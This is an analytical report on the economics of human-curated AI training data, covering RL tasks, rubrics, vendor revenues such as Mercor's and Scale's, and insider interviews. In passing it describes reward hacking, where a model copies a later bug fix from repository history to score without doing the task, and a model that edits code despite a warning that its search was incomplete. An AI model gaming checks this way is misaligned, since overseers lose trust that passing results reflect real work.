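# Will AI labs keep paying for human-curated training data as models generate their own?

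## What labs buy from people and what might replace it

AI labs develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They train these models partly on *human-curated data*, which people write, select, rate or check for that purpose. For example, a lawyer may write an ideal answer to a legal question, a physician may judge which of two diagnoses shows the better reasoning, and an engineer may build a faulty computer system for a model to repair. Labs buy much of this data from *data vendors*, companies that recruit the people and sell what they make. Well-known vendors include Mercor, Surge AI and Turing. The business has grown fast, and *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced a valuation of $20 billion for Mercor, which Foody and two school friends had founded less than four years earlier.

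Observers disagree about how long AI labs will keep paying for human-curated training data. Language models can now produce much of this data themselves, and some researchers expect models that learn directly from the work they do for users, much as a new employee does. What either development would replace depends on where people now contribute to training.

### Pre-training and post-training

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the model's outputs by some measure. In *pre-training*, the first stage, the model predicts what comes next in a passage of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the text that actually followed more likely. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training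 Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, both report more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

People wrote most of the text on the public web, but not to train models. Labs collect it with automated crawlers and from public datasets. They also pay for some of it. For example, Anthropic reports commercial licences with rightsholders, and OpenAI describes partnerships that may include access to archives. Such deals pay archive owners for existing human writing, not for new work, so they are only marginally relevant to this report. Vendors mostly sell data for later stages of training.

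*Post-training*, the later stages of training, uses demonstrations, ratings or rewards to shape what the model can do and how it behaves. The simplest data people produce for it is the demonstration, a prompt with an ideal answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the ideal answer just as it learned to predict web pages, which makes it more likely to give similar answers.

Preference ratings work less directly. A person sees two or more answers to the same prompt and ranks them. The lab then trains a separate model, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that fits the rankings. In the usual formulation, the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Once the reward model fits the rankings, it can score millions of new answers that no person has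 seen, and the lab trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. A few thousand hours of human judgement can therefore guide a large amount of training. Anthropic still pays for such judgement. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, it says that it engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

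But ratings reward answers that people like, and developers came to worry that chatbots trained this way sounded clever without being reliable. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code and check if it works. The labs responded by setting out to create comparable tests for other professions, and have paid billions of dollars in all for professionals to write down what counts as doing a job well, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long report on the people who do this work.

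Those tests are used for *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. The model works in an *RL environment*. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at labs and start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe one environment that is a code repository, where the task is to fix a bug. Another is a copy of Excel, where the task might be to build a table of revenue by region from raw figures. A single copy can support hundreds of different tasks. Each task also needs a *verifier* to check whether the output is right. For code this can be a set of tests, and for mathematics a proof checker. For a legal memo or a financial analysis it is usually a person, or a model applying a *rubric*, a list of scoring criteria written by an expert.

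A task does not stay useful forever. Common RL algorithms compare several attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one person thought a lab might discard a task once the rate reached about 70%. This matters to vendors because even a lab with a large stock of tasks must find harder ones as its models improve, though people may not always be the ones who write them.

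### One task from order to delivery

Labs can order data to address a specific weakness in a model. 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, a Chinese trade report on Mercor, gives the example of a lab whose model keeps making the same mistakes in a certain kind of contract analysis. The lab asks for new tasks and scoring criteria that target those mistakes, either to measure them or to train the model to stop making them.

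The vendor then recruits the workers. One Mercor advertisement that 周 reproduces sought a lawyer with an advanced degree, native Mandarin and at least two years of practice in China, for 20 or more hours a week over about two months, at $70 to $80 an hour. Applicants had to pass two interviews with an AI system and then a paid work trial on the project itself. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, describes the usual interview as a 20-minute video call in which a voice program asks about the applicant's résumé and field. Applicants then go through identity and background checks and sign a confidentiality agreement. Those hired may never learn which lab they are working for. A copywriter under the pseudonym Katya told a reporter, in an account carried by 凤凰网, that managers spoke only of "the client".

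Katya's project had several hundred people on it. They made up questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail the criteria that made the answer ideal. One such task took hours. According to *RL Studio (RLS)*, Mercor's guide for workers on its task platform, a *writer* creates and submits a task, which typically consists of a prompt, any input files and a rubric. A *reviewer* claims it and either approves it or sends it back with comments. The task's status changes from "Pending" to "In Review" and then to "Approved", "Needs Edits" or "Discarded". New writers may work on only one task at a time until a reviewer has approved their first. Review can be slow. In a Longreads piece, a screenwriter recalls waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to talk a task through with a reviewer.

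Labs keep the tasks they commission private, so the best-documented example comes from a benchmark, a set of tasks for measuring models. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra et al., 2026) describes 200 software tasks that Mercor built with Cognition, an AI coding company. In half of them, a model must find and repair a fault in a running system. Building one of these tasks goes roughly as follows.

1. An engineer with at least three years' experience starts from a real fault in a public software project and the change that fixed it. The fix must be at least 100 lines long and touch at least three files.
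2. The engineer builds the environment: a workspace holding the code, tools for storing and searching logs (the running record that a program keeps of its own activity), and a chat and ticket system.
3. The engineer scripts 500 to 1,000 lines of log entries from normal operation and mixes in 10 to 20 lines that show symptoms of the fault. Real public discussions among the project's developers supply the chat history.
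4. Two further files complete the task. One contains the reference fix, which shows that a solution exists, and the other contains tests that the model does not see.
5. Engineers who worked on the task write a rubric for the quality of the repair. "Mutex must be locked before reading current values" is one of the criteria (a mutex is a device that stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once).

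The model then receives a summary of the user's complaint and a description of the relevant parts of the code, and has an hour to fix the fault. It gets no failing test, so it has to search the logs. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 isolated the error by narrowing its search results from 15,729 characters to 264. DeepSeek V3.2 made one broad query on the same task and edited the code despite a warning that the result was incomplete. The verifier requires that tests broken by the fault now pass and that tests that passed before still pass.

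Rubric scores can differ widely from test results. On the other half of the benchmark, where models connect several business applications, Kimi K2 Instruct earned 75.0% of the rubric marks but completed only 18.3% of the tasks. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, applied the rubric. 周 reports Mercor's statement that AI and human graders agreed 89% of the time on a related benchmark. That is a vendor's figure for its own product, and even if it is accurate, the graders disagreed on about one judgement in nine.

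A task that a reviewer has approved may still have little value to the lab if it allows *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. For instance, a model set to fix a bug may find a later version of the project in the repository's history and copy the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a task, and one founder said that it took "many many iterations" to achieve. Much of what a lab pays for is therefore checking the task, which is sometimes a larger part of the work than writing it.

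Fault-finding tasks like these can be used for training as well as measurement, although Mercor keeps the full APEX-SWE set private so that nobody trains on it. A lab may not need many tasks. Mercor (2026) reported that an open model improved at professional work, most of all in corporate law, after training on just 874 expert-made tasks. However, the model started from a pass rate of 3.8%, and gains are easier to make from such a low base.

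The tasks also quickly become easier for new models. In March, *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Software Engineering* (Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026) reported a best score of 33.3% on the fault-finding half. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scores 63.5% on Mercor's current leaderboard, *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs*.

### Synthetic data and learning in deployment

*Synthetic data* is training material that a model produces, whether or not anything checks it. At one extreme, a lab adds a model's text straight to the training corpus. At the other, a model attempts thousands of tasks, and only the attempts that a verifier accepts become demonstrations for the next model. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the sources of synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, and says it uses such data where specialised material is scarce. Vendors also sell scarce specialised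 material, so synthetic data competes directly with their products. Yet OpenAI also writes in the same document, dated September 2026, that "OpenAI and our vendors create data", and mentions work with experienced professionals, so at least one leading lab was using both. The main technical worry about synthetic data is *model collapse*, a loss of quality or variety when models train repeatedly on model output. It is also hard to separate synthetic data from human data. A demonstration that a model wrote and an expert's rubric approved is synthetic, but it rests on human work. Contractors may also use language models, and one researcher asked Barber and Denain how a lab could be sure that its contractors were "not just using LLMs".

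*Learning in deployment* means updating a model's weights from what happens while people use it. Present practice mostly falls short of that. Subject to users' settings, OpenAI and Anthropic may add conversations to their training data, but they do this in batches, and a model that picks up a user's habits within one session has not changed its weights. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) argued that a system that could learn as humans do would make the whole supply chain of RL environments pointless, and that if such a system were close, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". A person does not need hundreds of practice tasks to learn a spreadsheet program, and a model with the same *sample efficiency* (how much a system learns from a given amount of data) could learn it on the job. Patel later described the labs as betting instead that training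 in enough environments will yield an agent so general that it can pick up new skills within a single session. That approach needs a great many environments first, but if it succeeds, the need for more could shrink too.

### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about the future of this trade often treat three questions as one. The first is the technical question of whether training still needs human input, and experiments and published training methods bear on it. The second is whether total spending on that input grows. That total depends on both price and quantity, and it should include the wages of a lab's own staff as well as its purchases. The third is whether outside vendors receive the money. That depends on who organises the work, which a lab can change without altering its training.

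An example with invented figures shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a lab buys 10,000 expert tasks from a vendor at $1,000 each, within the $200 to $2,000 range that Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly reported. The next year, the lab might do any of the following.

| What the lab does next | Does it still need people? | Total spending on them | Vendors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires its own experts, who make 15,000 tasks at $800 each | Yes | Up from $10m to $12m | Nothing |
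| Has models draft 30,000 tasks, which a vendor's experts check at $200 each | Yes, for checking | Down to $6m | $6m |
| Does the same with 80,000 tasks | Yes, for checking | Up to $16m | $16m |
| Lets the model learn from users' corrections | Yes, but the users are not on the payroll | Nothing | Nothing |

In every row the training needs people, and the vendor's income runs from nothing to $16 million.

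There are already real examples of the first row. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". A lab that builds its own tasks avoids the vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities secret, and in fields such as AI research its own staff may be the best experts available. Anthropic also says it may train on data from its employees' use of internal models, which is human input with no vendor involved. But a vendor can staff a large project faster than a lab can hire, and much of the work is dull. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, gives the example of copying existing websites for models to practice on, a slow job that labs have mostly outsourced.

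Vendors can also find other buyers. Foody says Mercor's new money will help it sell the same expert network and testing methods to large companies that want to adapt models to their own work. If that succeeds, Mercor's revenue could keep rising while the labs pay it less, and total vendor revenue would be a poor guide to lab spending.

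## Financial records: what labs spend and vendors earn

Most public figures on the training-data trade come from vendors, who publicise their sales when they want investors. Labs say little about their purchases. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, explains that a request for a particular kind of data could show where a lab is trying to improve its models, so labs tell even their suppliers only what the suppliers need to know.

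### Mercor's sales and margins

Mercor has the fullest financial record. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, a July 2026 report by the news site The Information on one of Mercor's financial documents. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that, or $559 million, came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop.

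Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which leaves roughly $205 million for the half-year to cover salaries, computing and everything else. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, therefore warned that the headline number is gross revenue. That number measures what customers spend with Mercor, but the contractors' two thirds is a better measure of what reaches the people who make the data.

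Mercor has been keeping a larger share of what its customers spend. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If contractor pay makes up nearly all of the direct cost, contractors received about $73 of every $100 that customers spent in 2025 and $67 in the second quarter of 2026. Growth in Mercor's revenue therefore slightly overstates growth in pay for human work. Mercor spends some of what it keeps on AI, and Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on inference (running trained models) as on employee salaries. If it buys inference from the labs that are its customers, they get part of their money back.

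### Checking the figures against each other

Vendors often quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Foody posted in July that Mercor's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). By that method, Mercor's June revenue was about $167 million. That leaves $447 million for January to May, or about $89 million a month, so June's revenue was nearly twice the monthly average for the previous five months.

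Mercor's payments to contractors are more consistent with its revenue in the earlier months than in June. 周 cites Mercor's disclosure in May that it was paying more than $14 million a week to over 30,000 active contractors, which comes to about $728 million a year. If that is two thirds of revenue, Mercor was earning at a rate of about $1.1 billion a year, almost exactly its average for January to May. At the June rate, the same share would have been about $26 million a week.

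A company could get from one figure to the other only by growing quickly. If revenue had risen by the same percentage every month, reaching $167 million in June and $614 million over the half-year, it would have grown by about 25% a month, and payouts in May would have been about $20 million a week. "More than $14 million" may be a cautious minimum, or a number from some weeks earlier. June may also have included sales that need few contractor hours, such as finished datasets. Either way, the $2 billion is based on one strong month. The half-year total annualises to $1.2 billion, which is the safer figure for what customers were paying.

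The May disclosure also works out to about $470 a week per active contractor. A lawyer earning the $70 to $80 an hour that Mercor advertised would make that in less than seven hours. On average, then, the 30,000 contractors either work few hours or earn much less per hour than those lawyers.

According to 茄子's summary, Mercor's revenue for the half-year was 70% higher than in the same period a year earlier, and also higher than in the whole of 2025. The 70% probably compares the half-year with some other period. If it were year-on-year growth, Mercor would have earned $361 million in the first half of 2025 and less than $253 million in the second, a fall of at least 30%. That would be strange, because investors raised their valuation of Mercor from $2 billion in February 2025 to $10 billion in October. If the 70% is instead growth over the whole of 2025, Mercor's revenue that year was $361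 million.

### A few large buyers

Mercor depends on customers who can leave at short notice. In March 2026 it suffered a supply-chain attack, in which intruders reach a company through its outside software or services. Wired reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and the work had not resumed by late July. Mercor still had a strong June, so orders from other customers were evidently rising fast enough to make up for the loss of Meta, one of the largest companies in the field.

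Projects can also end while the customer relationship continues. In November 2025 a Mercor project for Meta called Musen, which dealt with short videos, stopped suddenly. 周 relays a Forbes account in which contractors said the project's chat group had more than 5,000 people at its peak. Some had earned $21 an hour and were then invited to another project at $16. Mercor called the reporting inaccurate, and Foody later said the company had told workers from the start that the project was temporary. In either version, a lab could hire thousands of people through a vendor and let them go without changing its own payroll. Labs presumably pay for that flexibility, which makes one month's vendor revenue a poor guide to the next.

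Investors still put $750 million into Mercor's November 2026 round, which valued the company at $20 billion, twice the figure of a year earlier. Some of that money went to employees, because the round included a tender in which investors bought their shares. Riley notes that Mercor has not said how the total divides. The valuation is ten times the June revenue run rate and, if Mercor keeps 33% of revenue, about thirty times gross profit at that rate. Nvidia, which 周 describes as an important Mercor customer, took part in the round. The labs already supply nine tenths of Mercor's revenue, so the price makes more sense as a bet on the business customers it hopes to win than as evidence about lab budgets.

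### Scale's losses and its rivals' gains

Scale AI was one of the largest data vendors until 2025. Bloomberg reported its 2024 revenue as about $870 million. SemiAnalysis gives more than $1.4 billion, above a chart credited partly to Sacra, a firm that estimates the revenue of private companies. Most likely, the lower figure is the revenue Scale earned over the year and the higher one is its run rate at the end. A company whose run rate grew by a steady percentage each month, from $500 million in January to $1.4 billion in December, would earn about $870 million over the year. That makes $870 million the figure to compare with other vendors' annual revenue. At the time, Scale expected sales of $2 billion in 2025.

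Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for nearly half of the company, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. SemiAnalysis reports that several labs mostly stopped buying from Scale to keep Meta from learning what data they wanted most. About a month after the deal, Scale cut roughly 14% of its staff.

Scale AI has since turned towards other customers. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reports that its applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months. In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs in the team that makes data for leading labs. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, reports that Scale had about 1,300 employees by the middle of the year. Its revenue target for 2026 was more than $1 billion, about half of what it had once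 expected for 2025, and now includes sales of custom AI systems to hospitals, law firms and government agencies.

Scale's decline is weak evidence that labs want less human-curated data, because the labs had a different reason to leave and other vendors took up the work. SemiAnalysis describes Surge AI as an established, larger player, and in January 2026 estimated its annualised revenue at close to $1 billion. Surge is private, as are Turing and Handshake, which both started in recruitment, and none of the three publishes accounts. Snorkel AI's run rate reportedly rose from $20 million to $350 million, but that growth is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the money it pays to contractors.

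Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and these show how much a vendor can depend on one customer. Appen, an Australian company that built its business on large crowds of part-time workers, reported revenue of about $388 million in 2022 and $273 million in 2023. Google accounted for about $83 million of the 2023 total and ended its contract early in 2024. Innodata, an American company with a long history in routine data work, nearly doubled its revenue, from $87 million in 2023 to $171 million in 2024. So the older kind of vendor could still grow if it kept a few technology companies as customers.

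### The work that shrank and the work that grew

Within this total, labs have been shifting their spending from large volumes of simple work to harder tasks. Faisal describes demand as moving from raw labelling towards specialised evaluation and custom systems. The end of Musen, a large project that paid modest wages, fits that pattern. Mercor's growth came from professionals who write tasks and rubrics. Still, the evidence that simpler work has declined is mostly individual contracts that ended. No vendor publishes revenue by type of task, so outsiders can't tell how much the simpler work has shrunk in total.

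RL environments are easier to trace because separate companies formed to sell them. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 by January 2026, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Some of them make copies of websites, which often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Even 500 copies would cost only $10 million, less than 2% of Mercor's revenue for half a year. The more elaborate environments, and the expert-written tasks inside them, must account for much more of the spending. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up in this field, in July 2026.

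The newest product is records of real work. Ooak, a Paris company, licenses emails, chats and project files from companies, removes personal details, and turns the records into training environments. For example, an inventory order can be linked to the record of whether the goods arrived, which lets the lab check a model's answer. Ooak's chief executive told Shao that it had passed $100 million in annualised revenue, based on the average of the past two months. It had three people in June and about 30 by December.

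The run rate is based on perhaps $17 million of actual sales, so it is a weak guide to a full year. Ooak pays $50,000 to $1 million for most licences and has signed about 70 organisations. If each had signed one deal at the top of that range, Ooak would have paid out $70 million. Some of this money therefore buys work that companies had already paid people to do, much as archive deals do for published text. Ooak's staff still curate the data by reviewing each dataset, but this takes far fewer hours than experts need to write tasks from scratch. If records of this kind replace some expert-written tasks, vendor revenue could hold up while pay for new human work falls.

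### Human data against computing power

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that human data cost 3.1 times as much as training compute in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenue of major data vendors, such as Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported compute cost of training leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3.

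The two figures differ in scope, as the paper partly acknowledges. The computing figure covers only the final training run of each released model, leaving out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. The data figure covers the vendors' revenue for the whole year, regardless of which customer paid or which model used the data. Some of that revenue is probably counted twice. According to 周, Mercor once recruited more than a thousand engineers for leading labs through Scale. If any of that work took place in 2024, the same dollars appear in both companies' revenue.

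Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. The 88-fold figure looks like an average of the companies' growth rates, in which one tiny company can outweigh the rest. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor, which started from almost nothing, drives the result. The whole market cannot have grown that much, because Scale alone earned $870 million in 2024, and dividing that by 88 gives about $10 million, which is implausibly little for 2023.

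Zhu and Kang's case studies show that the comparison between data and computing costs depends heavily on what one counts. MiniMax, a Chinese lab, spent about $500,000 on computing to train its M1 model with RL, using roughly 140,000 samples. If people had made those samples at $100 each, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. The $100 price is hypothetical, and Zhu and Kang note that a lab can also take such data from another model. The $500,000 is also a tiny part of MiniMax's computing bill. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of three labs, using share-offering documents for two of them. It found that MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and development in the first nine months of 2025, when it released M1. The $14 million would be about a tenth of that.

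| Spending, $ millions | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, together with everything else | 48 | 72 |
| Everything else | counted with staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The table has no row for human-curated data. For MiniMax and Z.ai, purchases from vendors would fall under "everything else", along with marketing, offices and other costs. Even if that whole row were data, MiniMax would have spent 1.7 times as much on computing for research, and Z.ai almost four times as much. A lab's own annotators would count as staff, but adding the entire payroll would still leave the total well below computing at Z.ai and just below it at MiniMax ($134 million against $142 million).

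Anthropic's column is less certain because it rests on press reports of the company's own projections. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, and Epoch AI assumes all of it went to computing, though it could include some data purchases. It seems very unlikely that Anthropic spent more on human data than on computing, because that would have required several billion dollars in 2025, when the biggest vendors were each earning around $1 billion or less from all their customers.

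Epoch AI's figures are therefore the better guide to what labs spend. Zhu and Kang's ratio is closer to an estimate of what it would cost to repeat a finished training run with freshly made data. A company copying a known recipe might well pay more for data than for computing, but a leading lab's computing bill also includes the many experiments it runs to find the recipe.

A fuller account might come from the labs' own filings as they go public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it sells shares in the United States, is dated October 26. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws ten main points from a close reading of the filing. They cover revenue, cash and about $800 billion in computing commitments, and none of them concerns the cost of data. This suggests that data is not among the filing's prominent expenses, but it is weak evidence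 on whether Anthropic itemises the cost, because ten points could easily miss a line in the accounts.

### What Chinese labs pay American vendors

According to one widely repeated estimate, the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces the figure to Forbes, which got it from two entrepreneurs, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data labelling in general, with no separate amount for RL environments.

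The estimate averages $83 million per lab. In early 2025, Z.ai was spending about $96 million a year on everything except computing and staff. If Z.ai is one of the six labs, it could hardly have paid the average then, and larger companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent must pay most of the total. They can afford to, so the estimate is plausible, but no public document confirms it.

The evidence that American vendors sell training data to Chinese labs is stronger than the evidence of how much they sell. The newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine American vendors, including Mercor, Surge and Turing, to work for Chinese labs, though the strength of the evidence varied by vendor. Data it reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these helped considerably to improve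 the labs' models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people with knowledge of Mercor's plan to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win Chinese model developers as clients.

Local competitors may take some of that business. SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese venture capital firms are trying to build vendors that would charge Chinese labs less. One such company has just $30 million in orders, according to the headline of The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*. If these companies succeed, American vendors could lose revenue while Chinese labs spend as much on human work as before, or more.

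### Reading vendor revenue as a measure of lab spending

Vendor revenue excludes the data work that labs do themselves. OpenAI has been building an in-house team for human data, and *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) describes engineers in a unit of 6,500 people whom Meta drafted to label data. They probably earn more than most contractors. If one in ten people in the unit spent a year on labelling at a cost of $300,000 each, Meta would have spent $195 million on human-curated data without buying any from vendors.

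Revenue also doesn't closely track hours of human work. SemiAnalysis notes that labs buy copies of websites once and reuse them for later models, so a lab can stop buying while it still depends on what people made. Forbes described standard datasets that vendors offer to several buyers, and each extra sale adds revenue with almost no extra work. SemiAnalysis thinks that Anthropic, which works with more than a dozen environment companies, wants many suppliers partly to drive prices down. It also points out that a lively market attracts investors who subsidise the vendors, so a lab may pay less than the data costs to make.

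The largest difficulty is that the labs' total spending has been rising so fast. What labs pay to vendors is the product of three quantities:

payments to vendors = total lab spending × share spent on human-curated data × share of that bought from outside

Suppose a lab's total spending rises from $10 billion to $40 billion, while the share spent on human-curated data falls from 10% to 5% and the vendors' share of that data spending falls from 80% to 60%. The vendors would report 50% growth in income, from $800 million to $1.2 billion, although the lab had halved human data's share of its budget and moved much of the remaining work in-house. Neither change would show in the vendors' accounts until the lab stopped growing.

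Something like this may already be happening. Anthropic's revenue was $4.5 billion in 2025. Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months, which puts the second quarter at about $11.6 billion, or roughly ten times the 2025 quarterly average. If Mercor earned $361 million in 2025, its $2 billion run rate in June 2026 was between five and six times as high. Even by the figure most favorable to it, Mercor grew more slowly than one of its main customers. The comparison is rough, because revenue is not the same as a budget and Mercor is only one of Anthropic's suppliers. But a vendor's sales can rise more than fivefold while shrinking as a share of what labs can afford to spend.

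## Interviews and reports from inside the data trade

Financial records show how much labs paid for data, but not what they got for the money, how long the data stayed useful, or whether they would rather have made it themselves. The people who buy, sell and produce the data know more, but most speak anonymously and many have a product to sell.

### What a task costs

The most detailed testimony comes from Barber and Denain, who heard from 18 people at RL environment start-ups, leading labs and "neolabs" (newer AI developers) in early 2026, nine on calls and nine by text or email. Four others checked the findings without adding to them. This is a small sample of the industry, and some of the figures below come from only one or two people.

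Several interviewees agreed that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder said $20,000 was possible but rare. A good environment costs more. One interviewee mentioned about $300,000, or 15 times the usual price of a website copy, for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace chat program. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Half of that would buy 250,000 tasks at $2,000 each.

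Chinese prices are similar. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a trade report based partly on unnamed sources, sellers ask 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430) for one record of a user's behaviour in an app, and about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) for a complete record of a piece of office work.

Labs pay extra to keep a task from their rivals. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. That multiple makes sense if the vendor could otherwise expect four or five buyers. A task that takes an expert a few hours and sells for $500 would then bring in $2,000 to $2,500 either way. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人 that the company designs some datasets for a single lab and sells others to several, which spreads the cost of experts, software and review across those buyers. Sean Cai's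 essay for data vendors, *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*, describes Anthropic as the lab most determined to get exclusive rights to a new kind of environment.

### Checking the work

Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main limit on supply. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy but managing them was hard. Another said only the difficulty of making enough good tasks kept the company from earning more. Founders have an interest in describing demand as unlimited, but a neolab researcher, who is a buyer, also complained about the "grunt work" of motivating contractors and checking their output. Poor tasks are expensive for buyers too, because a lab may spend more on computing for a task than on the task itself.

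In AI Engineer's *State of Data* (2026), an edited version of a talk, Cai claims that labs spread their orders over 20 to 30 vendors because they doubt that any one vendor can maintain quality at scale. Cai is well connected but not consistently reliable, and he also offers to appraise vendors' data. In the same talk, he put annotation spending at $10 billion to $15 billion per lab per year. That is more than twice what Mercor, Surge and Scale together appear to earn in a year from all their customers, so it is hard to believe even allowing generously for in-house work.

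The most dramatic account of poor quality comes from China. 虎嗅's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) follows a 5-million-yuan order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. The lab paid 50 yuan per item. The main contractor kept nearly 40% and passed the work on at 30 yuan, the next firm kept at least half of that, and the students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan, or 3 to 6% of the lab's price. Mercor's contract workers get about two thirds of the lab's price. Labs usually inspected only 3 to 5% of a delivery, so the contractors took care over the first 5% and used scripts to fill in the rest.

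虎嗅 heard the story second-hand, and one bad order may not be typical. A buyer could also easily catch this kind of fraud by checking items at random. If 95% of the items were bad, the chance that ten random items would all be good is about one in ten trillion. The scheme only worked because the contractors knew which items the lab would read. Subtler faults are harder to find because, for example, the person checking a medical answer needs to know medicine.

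Even specialists miss many problems in the data. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks, and that 59.4% of 138 tasks examined had substantive problems. Some Chinese labs now test purchases by training with and without a vendor's data, and they drop vendors whose data does not help. But the same batch can help one lab's model and do nothing for another's, so it is hard for vendors to build a reputation on quality alone.

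### Why old tasks stop being useful

Labs also retire tasks that have nothing wrong with them. A lab might discard a task once models pass it 70% of the time, but that figure appears to come from only one of Barber and Denain's 18 interviewees, who offered it as a rule of thumb.

A task is useful for RL only while attempts at it have mixed results. If a model passes a task 2% of the time, eight attempts have about a 15% chance of including a success, and 64 attempts have about a 73% chance. So pass rates as low as the interviewees' minimum work only if the lab makes many attempts at each task. At a pass rate of 70%, eight attempts still include both passes and failures about 94% of the time, so the model can keep learning from the task. A lab that drops such a task probably does so because the same computing power would teach the model more on a harder one.

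Labs can get longer use from a purchase by buying tasks of mixed difficulty. One person suggested including some with a pass rate of 0%, some at 5% and some at 30%. As the model improves on the easier tasks, it becomes able to solve some of the ones it always failed. Cai gives vendors a similar test. If a model never solves a task in 200 attempts, the task may be useful for measuring the model but will not train it.

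The rapid rise in scores on Mercor's fault-finding tasks suggests that the supply still runs down, possibly within months. 硅星人 reports that a lab may also turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by rewording and rearranging them, so a vendor that has supplied data for one branch of law has to move to another to make its next sale.

Because tasks are retired, human data is a recurring cost for labs, provided that people remain the best source of harder tasks. Mercor estimates that leading labs have so far obtained only 2 to 5% of the data they will need. That implies a total 20 to 50 times what they have now, but Mercor hopes to sell them that data. Cai is more pessimistic about tasks that experts invent for training. In his view, by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 could already solve most contractor-written coding tasks on its first attempt, and labs would increasingly need records of real work.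 If he is right, labs will keep paying for data, but more of the money will go to companies that own such records and less to people who write new tasks.

### In-house work and outside suppliers

Barber and Denain's interviewees said in-house work offers savings, secrecy and expertise, while vendors can staff a project quickly. Reports from later in 2026 add detail about both options.

Meta faced a staff backlash when it reassigned engineers to label data in-house. Stan reported that Meta's own technology chief called the reorganisation "atrocious". Kanchwala's *'Most People Find The Work Soul-Crushing'* reports that someone disrupted a livestreamed staff meeting with an expletive-filled outburst, and that Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged the distress in an internal memo. Engineers who joined to build software may leave if they have to label data, and replacing them could cost more than a vendor's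 margin.

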